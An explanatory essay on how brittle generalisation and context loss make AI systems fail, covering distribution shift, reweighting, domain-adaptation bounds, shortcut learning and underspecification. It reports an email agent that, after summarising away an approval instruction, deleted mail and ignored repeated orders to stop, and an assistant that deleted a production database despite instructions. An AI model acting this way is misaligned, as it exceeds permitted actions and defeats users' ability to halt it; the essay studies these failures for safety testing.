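# Brittle generalisation and limited memory in AI systems: how to anticipate, test for and detect the resulting safety failures

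## What brittle generalisation and limited memory are, and how they cause harm

Brittle generalisation means that an AI system performs well in the kinds of situation it was trained on but much worse, often without warning, in others. Limited memory means that a system loses something it needs to act safely, such as an instruction or a skill, or retains information that is no longer true. The two have different causes, but they tend to occur together because new situations often expose a weak memory.

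An incident in February 2026 shows the combination on a small scale. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent with access to her email. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and acting over many steps. According to her posts, which the programmer Willison (2026) copied to his weblog, Yue had asked it to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This worked on a small "toy" inbox and kept working for weeks, as Yue told a reader quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

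Then she used the agent on her real inbox, which overfilled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. OpenClaw's software responded with compaction, which replaced the earlier part of the session with a summary so that the work could continue. By Yue's account, the summary omitted her instruction to wait for approval. Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to clear out the inbox, including one labelled the "nuclear option", which would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 in the evening, Yue asked what was going on, told the agent not to do that, and then twice told it to stop. It kept running commands, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes by hand.

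The evidence for this incident is weaker than its fame suggests. Windows Central reported hundreds of deleted emails. By March, a speaker at Mobile World Congress was saying that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete emails, and cites a single news report. The diagnosis is Yue's own, and she was unsure of it because she had earlier deleted instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's configuration files and later wondered whether she had missed one. The lost instruction also explains only why the deletions started, not why they continued after new messages told the agent to stop. Those messages may have sat in a queue while the task ran, but the public accounts do not settle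 this. It is still plausible that the agent lost the instruction, and researchers have reproduced this kind of loss in controlled experiments.

The difference between the toy inbox and the real one was the length of the session. As an invented example, suppose Yue had watched thirty clean runs on the toy inbox. If the agent failed at a rate p, the chance of thirty clean runs would be (1 − p)^30, which drops to 5% when p is a little under 10%. Thirty clean runs would therefore have been decent evidence that the failure rate on small inboxes was below about 10%, but Yue had run no trials on inboxes large enough to trigger compaction.

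Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but it is a natural one. When a human assistant has respected "ask me first" for weeks, there is good reason to expect the same next week, even with more mail, because people who have understood a rule carry it with them. The agent's compliance depended on a sentence being present in a body of text, and it stopped complying when that sentence was gone. Describing the agent as having "understood" or "remembered" the rule led to the wrong prediction. Anyone who has to approve an AI system therefore needs to know whether the concepts people use for these systems can help anticipate and detect such failures, and which concepts do so best.

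### What training gives evidence about

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and training sets them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers begin with pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes. Post-training then includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers or actions are scored and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring ones more likely.

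In its simplest form, with a known right answer for each example, training looks for weights w that make the average error small:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is one of n training examples, y_i is the output the developers want for it, f_w(x_i) is the model's output, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference. In language model pre-training, x_i is a stretch of text and y_i is what comes next. The expression measures performance only on these n examples. Developers also test the model on examples they held back from training, and a good score is evidence that the model can handle examples it hasn't seen. But the held-back examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so the score is evidence about performance on the training distribution, the range and relative frequency of the situations the system saw in training.

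The formula puts no direct constraint on the model outside that range. Many functions fit the same examples equally well but disagree elsewhere, and the average error does not favour the one a user would want. If cows in the training photographs nearly always stand on grass, a model can score well by recognising grass. A feature like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut. The documented reliability failures that Bengio and colleagues list include misclassifying images when the lighting or background changes.

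A little arithmetic shows how much a good test score can leave out. Let q be the share of situations in use that are of a kind absent from training or very rare in it (out-of-distribution inputs), let e_in be the error rate on familiar situations and e_out the rate on the others. The error rate in use is

(1 − q) · e_in + q · e_out

The held-back test estimates e_in, not q or e_out. If, for illustration, e_in = 1%, q = 5% and e_out = 60%, the system fails about 4% of the time, four times the tested rate, and roughly three-quarters of its failures come from 5% of its work.

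A model trained on a large part of the internet can still be used in situations outside its training distribution, because a distribution consists of combinations and frequencies as well as topics. Emails are common in the training data, and so are instructions to ask first, but a very long session in which a summary has dropped such an instruction while the agent has permission to delete may be rare. We don't know whether it was rare for the model behind Yue's agent. It was certainly outside her own trial, and the same reasoning applies to a user's trial as to a developer's training set. Any difference between the training distribution and the situations in use is a distribution shift, and there are several kinds of shift with different remedies.

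Other branches of engineering also face new conditions, but they have better tools for handling them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that engineers can use control theory to validate an aircraft system and guarantee an extremely low chance of failure, but that modern machine learning has no comparable guarantee. A system can always meet a scenario that nobody knew about beforehand.

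### Where a system can hold information

Yue's instruction was in the context window. A system can also store information in two other places, and how a rule can be lost depends largely on where it is stored.

Training stores language, facts, skills, and general habits, such as refusing certain requests, in a model's weights. The weights normally stay fixed during use, whatever a user says, but developers change them between releases. Bengio and colleagues describe repeated fine-tuning as a common way to keep a large model up to date without the expense of a new pre-training run. This risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning when it trains on something new. An update can therefore make a model better at its intended tasks but worse at following a safety rule that nobody retested.

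The context window holds the current session, including the user's instructions, the documents and the output of every tool. People put their instructions there because they take effect at once, without training. But everything in the window competes for the same space. An instruction like Yue's is a side constraint, a standing condition on how a task may be done. A summary can keep the task (clean up this inbox) but lose the condition (ask first), and still look like a good summary of the work. This matches the account in Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, in which the agent retained the order only partly, if at all, and went on with its main task.

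Persistent memory consists of notes or records that an agent stores and reads again in later sessions. OpenClaw keeps these in a file named MEMORY.md, whose contents effectively survive compaction. After the deletions, the agent wrote Yue's rule into memory as a hard rule, along with an apology and a promise not to do it again. A person who makes such a promise has usually learned something, but the model's weights had not changed, so the promise would hold only as long as the software loaded the file and the model acted on it. Notes can also become outdated. For example, a note that a folder is safe to empty stays in the file after somebody has put contracts in the folder.

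So it is more useful to ask a vendor where the rule is stored, and what could remove it or make it false, than to ask whether the agent remembers it.

### An old complaint

The problem predates modern neural networks. Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s encoded a specialist's knowledge, typically as hand-written rules. McCarthy (1984), in *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE*, called them "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually could not detect their own limits. His example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. In its intended use, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and as well as specialists. But when told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestine, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably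 kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

MYCIN also failed in a second, much less dangerous way. When given the name of a bacterium that was missing from its database, it printed "unrecognized response", so the physician knew to look elsewhere. The cholera answer looked like every other answer, so the physician had no such warning.

John Holland, the computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms, made the same complaint with his co-authors in the 1986 book *Induction*. Bull and Kovacs quote the passage at the start of their introduction to *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*. Holland's remedy was learning. In his classifier systems, if-then rules competed with one another, and success strengthened them. *Adaptive Computation*, a survey of his work, explains that new rules came into play in novel situations but did not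 interfere in well-practised ones, so the system could keep adapting without losing what it had already learned. Holland wanted to solve the problems of novelty and memory together. Today's models do learn their behaviour from data, but most stop learning when people start using them, and their gaps are in situations the training data didn't cover, where earlier systems had gaps because nobody had written the rules.

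### Why these faults are safety risks

Brittleness and memory loss become safety risks as people stop checking a system's output or become unable to notice its errors. A clumsy translation is only a quality problem because someone reads and corrects it. MYCIN's cholera advice was survivable for much the same reason, since a physician would review the recommendation before treating the patient and would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too.

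These failures are hard to notice because there can be no visible sign of a problem. A neural network returns an output for any input it can process, and it doesn't flag inputs it fails to recognize unless someone adds a way to do so. Bengio and colleagues report that even leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates, and that users tend to trust answers that sound confident. They cite one study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, at a time when leading models could already pass medical exams. When an agent loses a side constraint, the failure is even harder to notice because the agent keeps working without raising an error.

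Using several copies of one model makes matters worse, because they share the same weak spots. If three independent reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 1% of the time, all three miss it once in a million cases. If the error comes from a gap in their common training, three copies of one model may all miss it nearly once in a hundred cases. This can happen even when the copies produce different text, which they often do because language models choose their words partly at random. Bengio and colleagues warn of such correlated failures among agents built on one base model, but add that evidence from deployed systems is still limited. For now, the concern rests more on how the systems are built than on recorded accidents.

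Speed also matters, because people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts directly than when a model drafts something for review. Yue was watching and understood within a minute that something was wrong, but still had to run to stop the agent. When an agent works overnight, nobody is watching who could intervene.

The usual way of scoring AI systems hides all this, because it counts successes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an average success rate treats a formatting slip and a deleted file as the same event. They recall that an AI assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Their own safety score follows the classical definition of risk:

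safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The second factor is the average severity of the violations that occur. They argue against including even the product of these factors in any overall grade, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average score.

### The disagreement over how well models generalise

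The severity of the underlying weakness is disputed. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models do so well on hard tests yet make strange mistakes at work, such as introducing a second bug while fixing the first, then bringing back the first when asked to fix the second. Sutskever suspected that developers, wanting good scores at release, take inspiration from the tests when they design the training. He compared models to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours, and said that another student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

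Sutskever argues that people have a better way of learning than models do. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but evolution may explain this, since good vision and movement mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, the likelier explanation is that human learning is a better method. The argument is suggestive, but Sutskever offered no measurement. It also combines the claim that models need far more data than people with the claim that what models learn is less robust, and one could be true without the other.

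On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026), the evaluation group METR estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, probably in large part through AI itself, with a range from 30% faster to three times as fast. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026), the programmer geohot calls his earlier expectation that progress would level off "dumb" and says the newest OpenAI model often writes a better small block of code than he does.

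If Sutskever's remark meant that models only do well on what their developers specifically trained them to do, it is wrong, because no model can recall a proof that did not yet exist. The claim about data has held up better. In the same post, geohot notes how little data a brain gets and concludes that models have much room to improve, and Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, reports that babies still learn language faster and more efficiently than language models do. Models' abilities also remain uneven. Kahn notes, in the article that reports the Riemann proof, that many models are still poor at basic office tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judges OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to be highly intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness.

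A highly capable system can still be brittle, because capability and brittleness are different quantities. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. A system that falls from 90% to 63% scores 0.7, while a weaker one that slips from 50% to 48% scores 0.96. They measure consistency by running each task several times, finding the success rate p for that task, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0. Both average 50% accuracy, but only the first lets a user learn which tasks to give it. Across 15 models and two sets of tasks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Those models are older than the ones of late 2026, so the gap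 may since have narrowed, but capability and brittleness would still need to be measured separately.

The Riemann proof also had an advantage that most work lacks. Lean rejects invalid steps, so a failed attempt wastes only time and computing power. If each attempt has an independent 0.001 probability of success, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%, so even a system that nearly always fails can settle a famous conjecture. If an agent instead takes 5,000 actions on live data, such as an inbox, and each has an independent 0.001 probability of doing something irreversible, the chance of at least one such accident is also about 99.3%, even though the agent avoids one in 999 of every 1,000 actions on average.

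## Describing the intended conditions and measuring departures from them

Lean, a proof checker, can reject an invalid step in a proof on any subject. No equivalent checker exists for AI systems that drive cars, work in clinics or handle email, so anyone approving these systems must rely on tests, which are evidence only about conditions like those tested. The first step is therefore to write down the conditions in which the system should operate. Without this description, nobody can say what the tests must cover or when the system is operating outside its intended conditions.

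### The operational design domain

The most developed descriptions of intended conditions come from automated driving, where engineers call them operational design domains. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the domain as the operating conditions a driving system is specifically designed for, including limits on weather, geography and time of day, and features that a road must have or lack. The manufacturer chooses these conditions. Under the original text, which the Commission has since amended, the vehicle must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and type of road. It must also anticipate leaving its domain and bring itself to a safe stop at the boundary. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road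 for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The January draft of those rules required manufacturers to describe their domain in similar terms, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Testers can use a description like this to decide what to cover, and the running system can use it to check whether it is still within the intended conditions. The guidance in the University of York's *Defining the operating environment* calls for evidence from manufacturers that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control to a driver. If the evidence for safety within those conditions is too weak, the manufacturer may have to narrow them.

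Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, had to do this in 2026. On 20 April one of its cars, with nobody inside, came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to the US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled the driving system in 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy it narrowed the system's "approved scope of operation", using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. In June it recalled 3,871 systems because the software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. It restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix (NHTSA, 2026).

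The car in the flood had detected the water, so the failure was in its response. The remedy also shows how to write a condition that the system can check in operation. Water depth is presumably hard to judge from a moving car, but a weather warning and a map are available before the car gets there. A condition that the system cannot check in operation is still useful to testers, but it gives no protection on the road.

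A domain belongs to one particular system. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) notes that it changes whenever the system's sensors or design change, so an update can make an existing description inaccurate. A domain is also distinct from the place where people will use the system, which may include conditions outside the domain, as the British standards body notes in its vocabulary (BSI, 2023). A company could specify city driving in all weathers, train its system on data from two dry summers, and launch it in a city that floods. The written domain, the training distribution and the conditions in use would then all differ, and a failure could come from a gap between any two of them.

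Even for cars, nobody can list every driving situation, so *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls instead for tests of all the essential scenarios. Most of the difficulty comes from combinations of conditions. If a tester divides each of seven conditions into five levels, there are 5^7 = 78,125 combinations to consider. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, observe that experts can often state the range of a single condition, such as an aircraft's altitude, but find it almost impossible to define beforehand how conditions affect one another when they depend on something as complex as weather.

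Their alternative is to derive the domain from recorded data. Each recorded situation x_i that belongs to the domain becomes a centre with an affinity α_i(x), which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines them:

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − α_i(x))

A new situation x counts as inside the domain if its combined affinity, α(x), reaches a threshold. Two recorded neighbours with affinities of 0.5 each, for example, give a combined affinity of 0.75. Developers set the threshold using held-back data and the share of valid situations they are willing to exclude by mistake. If a situation known to be outside the domain gets too high a value, the method shrinks the regions around the nearby centres. The method captures combinations of conditions that no expert wrote down. But α(x) measures only closeness to the recorded data, so a high value is not evidence that the model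 performs well there. The method also needs situations that can be described by a list of numbers, so it suits aircraft better than conversations.

### Why the list is harder to write for a language model

A language model accepts any text, and vendors sell the same model for legal research, tutoring and cleaning up inboxes. The nearest equivalent in driving is a "level 5" vehicle, which can drive everywhere. The international standards organisation ISO (2023) describes the domain of such a vehicle as unlimited. An unlimited domain excludes nothing, so it doesn't guide testers or set a boundary for the running system.

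Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that evaluating the risks of general-purpose models is "intractable" without a defined domain, because there are too many applications. She proposed assessing each intended use separately, much as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements because there is no standard assessment of a "generic" vehicle. Her template describes a use by its application, the people involved, the part of the system concerned, the protected characteristics (such as race or age) of those affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors go through the combinations and record what could go wrong. In one of her examples, a skin cancer classifier is more likely to miss cancers on darker skin because its training data represent some groups poorly.

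This reduces the problem, but the categories describe a system's purpose better than the conditions under which it fails. Summer Yue's toy inbox and her real inbox had the same application, the same user and the same kind of asset. They differed in length, which none of Khlaaf's headings covers, although she encourages assessors to add their own. A useful domain for that agent might have specified sessions short enough to need no compaction, permission to archive but not to delete, and a list of proposed actions for the user to approve. Ordinary software can check the first two without relying on the model's judgement.

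Other conditions are much harder to check. "The request is unambiguous" is a sensible limit, but the model may fail to recognise ambiguity. "The request resembles the training data" is more relevant, but most customers never see those data. They can, however, use several statistical methods to compare the cases the system was tested on with the cases it now receives.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input and y the right answer for it, which machine-learning researchers call its label. p(x) describes how common each input is, p(y) how common each answer is, and p(y|x) how likely each answer is for a given input. The probability of seeing an input and an answer together can be written in two ways:

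p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

A distribution shift changes this joint probability, and the three standard kinds differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed. All three can affect a spam filter.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. For example, someone starts a new job and receives emails full of unfamiliar vocabulary, but has the same idea of what counts as junk. In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. A spammer gets hold of the person's address, and junk rises from a fifth of the mail to half, but each kind of mail looks the same as before. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes. The person moves house, and the same newsletter from a local theatre that used to be welcome is now junk.

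Real shifts often combine covariate, label and concept shift, but telling them apart matters because the remedies differ. Covariate shift calls for evidence about the unfamiliar inputs, label shift calls for an updated estimate of how common each answer is, and concept shift calls for new labels because the old ones have become wrong.

Label shift can cause serious harm even when the system works exactly as before. Suppose a medical test has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it detects 90% of people who have a disease, and 95% specificity, meaning that it gives a negative result for 95% of people who don't. A specialist clinic validates the test on its patients, 20% of whom have the disease, and a screening programme then uses it on a population in which 2% have it.

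| Per 1,000 people tested | Clinic (20% ill) | Screening (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 180 | 18 |
| False positive results | 40 | 49 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 82% | 27% |
| Share of all results that are correct | 94% | 95% |

The share of positive results that are correct is the positive predictive value. With π for the proportion of people who are ill, it is

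sensitivity · π / (sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π))

A patient who tests positive in the screening programme is probably healthy, whereas one who tested positive in the clinic was probably ill. Overall accuracy has gone up slightly, so anyone tracking only accuracy would see an improvement. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that looks for dangerous actions by an AI agent. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a monitor with this sensitivity and specificity raises more than fifty false alarms for every dangerous action it catches.

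### Reweighting old evidence

Under covariate shift, old test results can still be informative if the tester adjusts for the new mix of inputs. Importance weighting does this by giving each old example the weight

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

Here S is the old setting, or source, and T is the new one, or target. (These weights have nothing to do with the weights inside a neural network.) An input that is five times as common in the new setting counts five times. If p(y|x) has not changed, the weighted average of the old errors equals the average error in the new setting:

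Σ p_S(x) · w(x) · error(x) = Σ p_T(x) · error(x)

Suppose a company tested a spam filter on mail that was 90% English and 10% French, and the filter misclassified 1% of the English messages and 10% of the French. Its average error was 1.9%. A new office receives equal amounts of both, so each English test message gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each French one a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The office should expect the weighted error, which is 5.5%. Developers can put the same weights into the training objective, so that errors on inputs that will be common in use count for more.

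Now suppose that the mail at the new office is 40% English, 40% French and 20% German. The old data contain no German, so p_S(x) is zero for German messages. Calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero, and there are no old German messages to apply it to. The English and French messages contribute 4.4 percentage points of error, and the German ones could add anything from 0 to 20 more. The missing German data are easy to overlook. The weights on the old messages now average 0.8 instead of 1, which is a clue, but software often rescales weights so that they average 1. The estimate is then 5.5% again, which is the estimated error rate for the English and French messages alone.

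A few German messages are not enough for a reliable estimate. If the old test set had 1,000 messages and only two were German, each of those two would get a weight of 100. A standard measure of the information in a weighted sample, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 46, so the 1,000 messages would carry roughly as much information as 46 from the new office. A mistake on one German message would move the estimated error by ten percentage points.

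### A limit on the error in the new setting

Weighting gives an estimate when the old data cover the new inputs. A more general approach looks for an upper limit on the error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived one for models that sort inputs into two classes:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left-hand side is model h's error in the new setting, which is what a buyer wants to know. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is its error in the old setting, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.

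The second term is half of a divergence, a measure of how far apart the two distributions of inputs are. It depends on H, the set of models that the training method could have produced:

d(S, T) = 2 · max |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|, over all pairs h, h′ in H

Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair of models. If it is small, models that mostly agree on the old inputs also mostly agree on the new ones. Counting disagreements does not require the right answers, so samples of unlabelled inputs from both settings are enough to estimate this term.

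The third term, λ, is the combined error ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) of h*, the model in H for which this sum is smallest. If even h* does badly, no model in H can do well in both settings, and a tester can infer little about the new setting from success in the old one.

In the new setting, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong, so ε_T(h) is at most their rate of disagreement there plus ε_T(h*). By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher in the new setting than in the old one. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities proves the bound.

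Only λ requires labels from the new setting, because it includes ε_T(h*). Ben-David and colleagues say that anyone with enough labelled data to estimate λ accurately would have no need to adapt an old model. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds similar terms in later bounds, the last of which usually needs at least some labelled data from the new setting. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) interprets λ as a mismatch in labelling, which is zero if both settings follow the same labelling rule and some model in H can express it.

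Concept shift therefore affects only λ, the one term that the tester cannot observe. Suppose the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes for 30% of them. A model that was perfect before now has an error of 30%. The old test still gives ε_S(h) = 0, the divergence is 0, and λ is at least 30%, since any model must be wrong about each changed input either before or after the change. The bound is correct, but a tester who assumed that λ was negligible would have concluded that the model was safe to use.

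Ben-David and colleagues made this assumption in their own experiment, with good reason. They classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products, such as books, DVDs and electronics, as sources. Words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product, so one good model for all of them probably exists. As their bound predicted, sources at a greater measured distance led to higher error on clothing reviews. The bound was useless as a numerical guarantee, because for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of random guessing.

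The full theorem also has a term for the uncertainty of estimating d from limited samples, which the experiment left out on the grounds that the samples were large. With the paper's 1,600-dimensional models and roughly 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product, this term comes to about 10, although the error being bounded cannot exceed 1. The term is even larger for large neural networks, which are far more flexible than those models. The bound is valuable because it shows what must be true for old evidence to apply under new conditions, but it does not give a number usable in a safety report.

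### Measuring a shift without labels

In practice testers use simpler measures, most of which work on unlabelled data.

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes one numerical feature, such as the length of an email, compares the share of values below each point in the two samples, and measures the largest gap. With 100 emails in each sample, the gap must reach about 19 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 100,000 in each, 0.6 points is enough. Because significance depends on the number of emails as well as the size of the shift, a busy service will find significant shifts all the time, most of them trivial, while a small one may miss a large shift.

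Testing one feature at a time also misses changes in how features combine. Suppose a driving system's old data had rain on 20% of trips and darkness on 20%, independently of each other, so 4% of trips were both dark and wet. In the new data, all the rain falls at night. Rain and darkness are each as common as before, so neither test detects a change, but trips that are both dark and wet have become five times as common.

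A classifier trained to tell old data from new can find this. The tester mixes the two sets in equal numbers, marks each example as old or new, trains a model to guess which is which, and measures its error e on examples held back from that training. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the error of the best such classifier in a class gives a simpler version of their divergence:

d = 2(1 − 2e)

The value of d is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (e is 50%) and 2 when it never makes a mistake. For the rainy nights, the best rule is to guess "old" when a trip was dark or wet but not both, and "new" otherwise. This rule is wrong 34% of the time, so d is 0.64. Testers can also learn what changed by looking at which features the classifier used. A high d on held-back data is good evidence of a shift, but a real classifier may be far from the best one, so a low d may only mean that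 it was too simple to find the shift.

The cheapest method is to watch the system's own outputs. In the medical example, 22% of results were positive in the clinic and 6.7% in the screening programme, a drop that anyone counting results would notice. If the tester knows that this is pure label shift, the count even reveals how common the disease now is. With r for the share of positive results,

π = (r − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

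which gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 2%, without a single new diagnosis. An agent's operator could likewise count the share of emails that the agent proposes to delete.

The calculation depends on sensitivity and specificity staying the same. Suppose the disease's prevalence falls to 2%, but something in the new population, such as a common harmless infection, also sets off the test and lowers its specificity to 79%. The share of positive results stays at about 22% because extra false positives offset the fall in true positives. Counting positives therefore misses the change, even though only about 8% of them are now correct. A classifier that compares the raw measurements might detect the infection, which is a good reason to use both methods.

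These methods compare whole sets of data. Flagging a single unusual input as it arrives is a separate, harder problem, because one input gives no distribution to compare.

### Why the size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm

Suppose a company's mail system starts adding a long legal notice to every message. A classifier can now tell old mail from new without error, so d reaches its maximum of 2. A spam filter that ignores such notices works as well as before. If the filter had learned the shortcut that messages with legal notices are genuine, it would now let all the spam through. d is the same in both cases because it measures only the change in the data, while the harm depends on how the particular filter uses that data.

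The divergence in the Ben-David bound partly corrects this. Some other measures become infinite as soon as new inputs appear where there were no old ones, but this divergence is large only if models in H also disagree about those inputs. It therefore ignores differences that wouldn't affect any model in H. However, it still uses the worst pair of models in all of H. Some of those models rely on legal notices, and the user's single model may not.

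Harmful shifts can also be tiny. If 0.5% of inputs are of a completely new kind and the rest are unchanged, even a perfect classifier can pick out only that 0.5%, so it is wrong 49.75% of the time and d is 0.01 on a scale that runs to 2. If the system fails on every new input, its error rate rises by at most half a percentage point, which would look like noise on most dashboards. Waymo's flooded road would likewise have barely registered in a comparison of all its trips that month. Whether such a small shift matters depends on what a failure does. Misfiling one email in 200 is a nuisance, but a taxi service would have to shut down if its cars drove into deep water on one trip in 200.

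A measured shift is still a reason to look closer. To find out whether performance has changed, someone has to determine the right answers for some of the new cases, which can take fairly little work. If a model gets all 300 of a random sample of new cases right, its error rate in the new setting is probably below 1%, by the same arithmetic as for thirty clean runs on a toy inbox. This check also covers concept shift, because the answers are new. It works poorly for rare kinds of input. A random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no example of a kind that makes up 0.5% of the work, so testers need to seek out or create such cases.

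## Testing performance when the data change

A test set held back at random from the training data can mislead testers. The model may have learned a shortcut that also works on the test set, or the training data may fit several rules, any of which the model could learn. Testers need to understand these causes to decide which cases to seek out or create.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the layout, it did no better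 than guessing, so it had learned to use position.

All three rules give the right answers on a test set with the training layout, so a larger test set of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Similarly, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. This helped it make correct predictions within the original hospitals, so it would score well on a random test set of their scans.

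Such rules are easy to overlook because people assume a system that performs like a person also works like one. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which rats seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. They recommend never crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. Before accepting that a model recognises pneumonia, a tester should therefore list what else in the scans predicts the diagnosis.

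### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training may not find a good rule even when one is available. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere.

They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. Their average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two copies would typically differ by nearly three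 points on the pixelated images and about a tenth of a point on the ordinary ones. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score wouldn't have helped much, because that score only weakly predicted accuracy on the pixelated images.

A medical model showed the same problem. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Performance varied more between copies on these images than on the standard test. Two copies had nearly identical calibration (how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right) on the four familiar cameras, but it differed clearly on the new one. The new camera supplied only 287 images, but the researchers calculated that the small sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

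If a shortcut predicts the answer in the training data, every retrained copy of the model will probably learn it. But if the training process is underspecified, retraining can introduce a new weakness even with the same data and code. A stress test is therefore evidence about only one set of weights, and the tester has to repeat it after retraining, before anyone approves the update.

### Building a more informative test

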